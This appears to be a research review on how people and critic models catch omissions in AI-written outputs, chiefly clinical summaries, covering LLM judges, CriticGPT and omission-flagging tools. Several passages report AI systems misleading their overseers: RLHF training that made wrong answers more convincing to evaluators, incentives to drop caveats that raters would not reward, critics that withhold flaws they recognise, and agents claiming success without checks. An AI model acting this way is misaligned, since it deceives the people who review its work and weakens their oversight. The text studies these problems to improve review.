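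Voluntary documents suggest where the gaps would be. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined about 32,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers attach to models on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, although a user would look for bad news in the last two. An empty section may only mean that a hobbyist never tested the model, so it deserves less suspicion than the same gap in a large company's report. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, lists what developers should disclose about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Like CONSORT, it makes gaps easier to find but doesn't check whether what developers report is true.

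### Whether readers judge the work better

A more complete report helps only if the developer uses it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing an agent's plan, log and report together, and marking any claim of success that has no corresponding check in the log. This seems sensible, but their study measured only the reports and not how people read them. They cite three user studies in which people found plain logs of an agent's actions cumbersome for checking its work. A display designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

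That result suggests a risk for fixed formats too. Five completed fields look thorough, so a developer may check the work less carefully. To test this, researchers could randomly give reviewers either a free summary or a fixed form for the same jobs and ask them to accept or reject each one. Some forms should say "none" where the agent did leave something out, to show whether reviewers trust the form too much. Others should describe complete work, to show whether the form merely makes reviewers reject more.

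## Helping people find omissions in language-model outputs

An empty field in a report form shows readers where something is missing. Most language-model outputs, such as summaries, letters and answers to questions, have no fields, so readers have to notice omissions without that help.

Here is a doctor's note about a 58-year-old man, next to a summary that a language model might write from it:

| Doctor's note | Summary |
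| --- | --- |
| Chest infection, with cough and fever for four days | Chest infection |
| Takes ramipril for high blood pressure | Takes ramipril |
| Face swelled up after penicillin in 2019 | |
| Doxycycline for five days | Doxycycline for five days |

Everything in the summary is true, but it omits the man's allergy. If it had wrongly listed warfarin among his medicines, a reviewer could have searched the note for "warfarin", found nothing and deleted the claim. Nothing in the summary would prompt the reviewer to search for the allergy. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) notes that an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify".

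Suppose a language model summarizes a patient's medical note and leaves out his penicillin allergy. Someone who sees only the summary may conclude that he has no allergies and prescribe amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin. A reviewer can check the summary against the note fact by fact, but that takes up much of the time the summary was meant to save. A reviewer who knows what a complete summary contains can instead notice that this one has no line about allergies. This works for allergies, which doctors routinely ask about, but not for a fact that matters only for this patient.

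The model usually has no motive for leaving out the allergy, unlike a seller with a bad product. Assuming the worst about everything the summary doesn't mention would therefore be a poor strategy, so the reviewer has to find the missing fact.

### How often reviewers notice

Recent studies of AI-written medical notes mostly report more omissions than invented facts (hallucinations). *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers notes that software drafted while listening to consultations, and *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* covers drafts for patients leaving an emergency department. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on summaries of patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts from those comments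 and cites an evaluation of GPT-4 by Williams and colleagues. The last row of the table comes from Asgari and colleagues, as reported in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

| Material | Omissions | Inventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 356 notes drafted during consultations | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes |
| GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
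| 147 summaries of patients' records | 46 | 5 |
| 50 emergency discharge drafts | 6 | 1 |
| 12,999 sentences from generated notes | 3.45% | 1.47% |

Although omissions were more common than inventions in the 356 consultation notes, evaluators rated omissions as potentially serious in seven notes and inventions in nine. The ten physicians wrote free-text comments, so the count of 46 includes only omissions that at least one of them noticed.

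There is less evidence on how often reviewers miss errors known to be there. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, so omissions may not be as much harder for people to catch as the allergy example suggests. But this was a single experiment on one kind of message, and a physician may find it easier to imagine a complete reply to a patient than a complete summary of a long hospital stay.

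In the study of emergency discharge notes, the AI drafts contained one invention and six omissions. The invention was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six physicians deleted it, all but the least experienced. To assess the omissions, the researchers checked notes that the same physicians had written by hand, and 21 of 36 left out the same item as the AI draft. They concluded that these items probably weren't critical. That may be right, but the physicians could also have overlooked the same things the model left out, in which case a physician's review would be unlikely to find them.

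Even readers who sense a gap may not act on it. In an experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read a news article about a library renovation, either the original or a version that AI systems had passed along 100 times. Readers of the degraded version scored 39 percentage points lower on factual recall. They also rated the information as less sufficient (2.86 versus 3.49 on a seven-point scale), but their support for the project did not differ significantly.

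### Critiques from a second model

If people miss most errors by themselves, a second model could list possible flaws for them to check, an approach called critique assistance. In an early test, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model both to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

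People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. In the summaries that were deliberately misleading, they also found the planted flaw 50% more often. The gain was largest for critiques about coverage, meaning what a summary had left out.

However, most of the flaws that assisted readers reported came from the model. They adopted about as many model critiques as the total number of flaws unassisted readers found. For every two flaws an unassisted reader found, an assisted reader reported about three, two from the model and one of their own. Assisted readers may have found fewer flaws themselves because the model had already listed the obvious ones, or because people search less once they have a list. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

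Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. A critic model called CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers from the same pool. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review.

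CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust this trade-off, because they generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and picked the one with the highest total:

total = predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false alarms and quibbles. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented ones. People helped mainly by filtering. They often kept or deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so what the team found depended heavily on what CriticGPT had already listed.

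CriticGPT attached each comment to a passage it quoted from the code. This format works for a faulty line, and sometimes for a missing safeguard that belongs beside a particular line. It is less suited to the omission in the summary of the 58-year-old's visit, because the summary has no sentence about allergies to quote.

### Asking whether anything is missing

Newer models are much better at writing and checking code but are still weak on omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes, each pair a complete note and a copy with one error. They removed a fact from 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202. A model read the transcript of the consultation and scored each note.

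With simple instructions, the judges gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration. For omissions, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. The biggest improvement came from having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The table shows how often four versions of the judge flagged a note when given only that note.

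| What the judge had to do | Alarms on notes with an omission | Alarms on complete notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check that everything in the note is supported | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also check that nothing important is missing | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| List the facts and check each one, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List the facts and check them in a single step | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Telling the judge to look for missing information quadrupled the number of omissions it caught, but it also flagged complete notes almost as often, so it was not much better at telling the two apart. Suppose that 20 of every 100 notes have an important omission, close to the 18% in the consultation notes. The second judge would flag about 33 notes, of which only eight would have an omission. The third would flag about seven, of which five would have one.

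Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an open question about what is missing gives a model nothing to compare with the text, while a list replaces that vague question with many specific ones. In an earlier test they describe, models that could compare two versions of a document side by side still missed deletions far more often than insertions. Marking each place where text had been removed helped a good deal, as labels on missing ratings helped Sah and Read's patients. But someone reviewing a real summary can't add such markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

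Even the best version in the table missed 63% of the omissions. All the methods had trouble when a fact appeared twice in a note and only one mention was missing, for example when the summary still included the doctor's decision to avoid penicillin but no longer included the reason. These results also depend on the model and its settings. The simple judges had to answer without extended reasoning, to keep costs low. With a simple prompt, a judge from Google's Gemini family that did reason caught about 20% of omissions and raised false alarms on 1% to 4% of complete notes.

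Models still struggle with other reviewing tasks. *Tampered ML* (2026) had leading models compare pairs of research proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their verdicts changed with the order of the proposals.

### Flags in front of clinicians

A tool that detects omissions helps only if reviewers act on its warnings. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians AI-written summaries and the original documents, and asked them to highlight important missing content and edit the summaries. In 37 of the 75 reviews, a tool had already marked sentences in the original that it classified as important and absent from the summary.

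| | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that clinicians highlighted or the tool marked | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79% figure counts every omission the tool marked, whether or not the clinician paid attention to the mark, so it doesn't show how many omissions clinicians noticed. The increase in what clinicians highlighted themselves, from 50% to 60%, could be due to chance. In an automated check, clinicians' edits corrected omissions to a similar extent with and without the tool. The tool showed clinicians more missing facts, but there is no clear evidence that the final summaries were more complete.

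The results are more reassuring about whether flags make people careless. The tool marked 56.7% of the omissions. If clinicians had gone on finding half of the rest, as they did without help, the total would have been

56.7% + 43.3% × 0.504 = 78.5%

which is almost exactly what Bedi and colleagues measured. There is no sign that clinicians stopped looking beyond the marks, although three people are too few to settle the matter, and they knew that their task was to look for gaps.

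The tool is less useful for long documents. When Bedi and colleagues set it to leave no more than 15% of omissions unmarked on average, it had to mark at least 62% of the sentences in the original for summaries of hospital stays, so a reviewer could almost as well read the whole record.

Lin and colleagues tried to shorten the list by training a model on clinicians' own summaries of 5,000 past hospital stays. The model predicts which sentences in a new record belong in the summary. A second model then checks whether the summary covers the 100 most important ones and raises an alarm for each that is missing. Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten strongest alarms for each of 25 patients. Both accepted about 30% of the alarms, only one accepted another 30%, and neither accepted the remaining 40%.

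When only one of two qualified clinicians accepts an alarm about an omission, it is unclear whether the alarm is false. The record usually shows whether a fact was invented, but whether a missing fact matters is a judgment. Fox and colleagues had the same problem when two leading models graded the importance of details and agreed barely more often than by chance. Written grading criteria improved agreement a lot. An independent clinician who used the criteria gave the expected grade to nine of twelve findings and was one grade off for the other three. Reviewers may need similar criteria before anyone can tell whether they flag too much or too little.

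### Training that rewards approval

Reviewers' weaknesses can also shape the model they are reviewing. Many language models learn partly from human ratings, so an answer that only looks good can earn as much as one that is good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this kind of training made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators who had limited time. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

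To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models with a perfect one, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. These models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, their explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

The experiment dealt with wrong answers, but the same incentive probably applies to omissions. Evaluators can't mark down an answer for missing a caveat they haven't thought of, and they may like the answer less if it includes the caveat. A model trained on their ratings would then get higher ratings by leaving it out. Its incentive would resemble a seller's, so readers would have reason to be more suspicious of what it doesn't mention.

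One response has been to change the reward, as OpenAI did by scoring a model's confession separately from its answer. Giving evaluators more time may not be enough. In the second of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people checked long GPT-4 answers by doing their own research online, and some also received research guidance from the model. People with and without this guidance became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

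The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. This is a particular problem for omissions, because writing a missing sentence takes more work than deleting an invented one.

### Answering first and checking sources

Reviewers should find it easier to notice what a model's output lacks if they form their own view before reading it. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) shows that asking people to decide before they see an AI system's recommendation reduces over-reliance. In the allergy example, the reviewer would first read the doctor's note and write down the four facts that any summary must contain. This list resembles the one that helped Fox and colleagues' judges, but whether this approach helps people find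 more omissions still needs testing.

Answering first doesn't fully protect people against a persuasive output. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions both unaided and with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was right, physicians whose unaided answer was wrong switched to the model's answer in 34% of cases without a supporting citation and in 77% with one. When the model was wrong, physicians resisted its advice in 92% of cases without a supporting citation but only 35% with one.

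A citation raised the chance of following good advice by 43 percentage points and lowered the chance of resisting bad advice by 57. If either the physician or the model is right whenever they disagree, these figures mean that citations improve decisions only when the model is right in more than 57% of disagreements. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to say that it did.

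Citations are also of limited help in finding omissions because they lead the reader only to passages that support what the model wrote. No citation would lead to the passage about penicillin, since it supports nothing in the summary. To find it, the reader would need the whole source. The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study had the whole source even without the tool, and had instructions to look for gaps, yet they found only half of the omissions.

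### Checklists, warnings and practice

A checklist could at least make sure that reviewers look for allergies. People who had to answer item by item found far more gaps in reports of clinical trials, though they also raised more false alarms. Choosing the items is difficult. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the software most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms they had reported, so clinicians could concentrate on these. But Fox and colleagues describe an audit of 565 notes from three other products in which the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. A list that suits one product could direct reviewers away from another's most serious gaps.

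The evidence for warnings is weak. Recchia and colleagues told all their participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", so the experiments can't show what effect the warning had. Participants still became more confident in wrong answers despite it. A general warning also doesn't indicate where to look, which was a weakness of the standard warning on investment funds.

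Practice with planted omissions would show reviewers the right answer, which ordinary work rarely does. Someone could review a note, mark what is missing and immediately see the removed fact in the transcript. The most successful treatment at Harvard also gave people immediate feedback on their own judgment. The idea is promising, but nobody seems to have measured its effect with language-model outputs yet.

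An experiment with the opposite kind of practice suggests that early experience matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every group started with the reliable run, so its effect is unknown, but practising only on good outputs is clearly a poor way to prepare reviewers for bad ones.

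Planted omissions also need to resemble real ones. In McAleese and colleagues' study, the bugs that programmers inserted were harder to spot and usually more serious than the ones ChatGPT produced naturally. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note and succeeded 71 times; they often failed because the fact was also mentioned elsewhere. Reviewers who practise only on facts that are completely missing may not recognise the more common case in which part of the fact remains.

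### Better detection or more rejection

Practice material should include complete notes too, because otherwise reviewers, like auditors, may just learn to reject more. Too many false alarms can also make people stop using an aid.

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment shows why the overall result can hide such a shift. They asked 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. They did better than the other half when the model was wrong, but not overall. When the model is right 75% of the time, a 12-point gain on its wrong answers adds only 3 points to overall accuracy, and a 4-point loss on its right answers cancels that.

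Experts can search carefully for errors without over-reporting them. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists checked radiology reports, some with planted errors, without knowing how many there were. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they recorded only three errors, none significant. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they recorded an average of 4.2. Only 9% of the errors they recorded were omissions, however, so the result mainly shows that they were careful with errors visible on the page.

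### When the critic chooses the flaws

A critic that lists flaws is also a sender that chooses what to show. A reviewer who reads three valid criticisms of a summary may treat them as the complete list, just as an investor may treat an advertised fund as typical. An empty list can mislead in the same way. With Fox and colleagues' two-step judge, if 20 of 100 notes have an important omission, about 15 of those 20 get no alarm, and neither do about 78 of the 80 complete notes. The chance that a note without an alarm still has an omission is therefore

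15 / (15 + 78) = 16%

which is hardly lower than the 20% the reviewer started with.

If the critic and the writer come from the same model, whatever led the writer to treat the allergy as unimportant may also lead the critic not to flag its absence. Using a related model to measure the critic's performance can hide this problem. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to define the true omissions and the smaller GPT-5-mini to find them, so an omission that both models overlooked would not count as a miss. They acknowledge that related models may make related errors, and they tested the effect for invented facts by adding errors to the reference labels that matched GPT-5-mini's own mistakes. In one set of hospital documents, the share with an unmarked invention rose to 27%, compared with the tool's target of 15%.

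Learning from people doesn't remove blind spots either. Lin and colleagues' detector predicts what clinicians would have included, so it will tend to miss whatever clinicians habitually leave out. A critic model from a different developer might have different blind spots, but many models are trained on similar text. COVERAGE-TRACE replaces a fact in the source, for example by changing a penicillin allergy to a latex allergy, and measures whether the same summary becomes less probable, rather than asking for an opinion about the summary. The probability should drop sharply if the summary mentions penicillin, but change little if it leaves the allergy out. Somebody still has to choose which facts to replace.

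A critic may also fail to mention a flaw it could have recognised. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear trend of the gap closing as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate". The gap could be a harmless limit on what models can explain, but to a reviewer it looks the same as deliberate withholding.

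Training can also make a model more likely to leave things out. CriticGPT was trained on programmers' ratings of its critiques, so it might have received little reward for pointing out a flaw that the raters couldn't understand or verify. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by planting known bugs and having raters judge whether each critique had caught them. The model could then be rewarded for catching a bug that the raters would have missed by themselves, as long as someone had thought to plant it.
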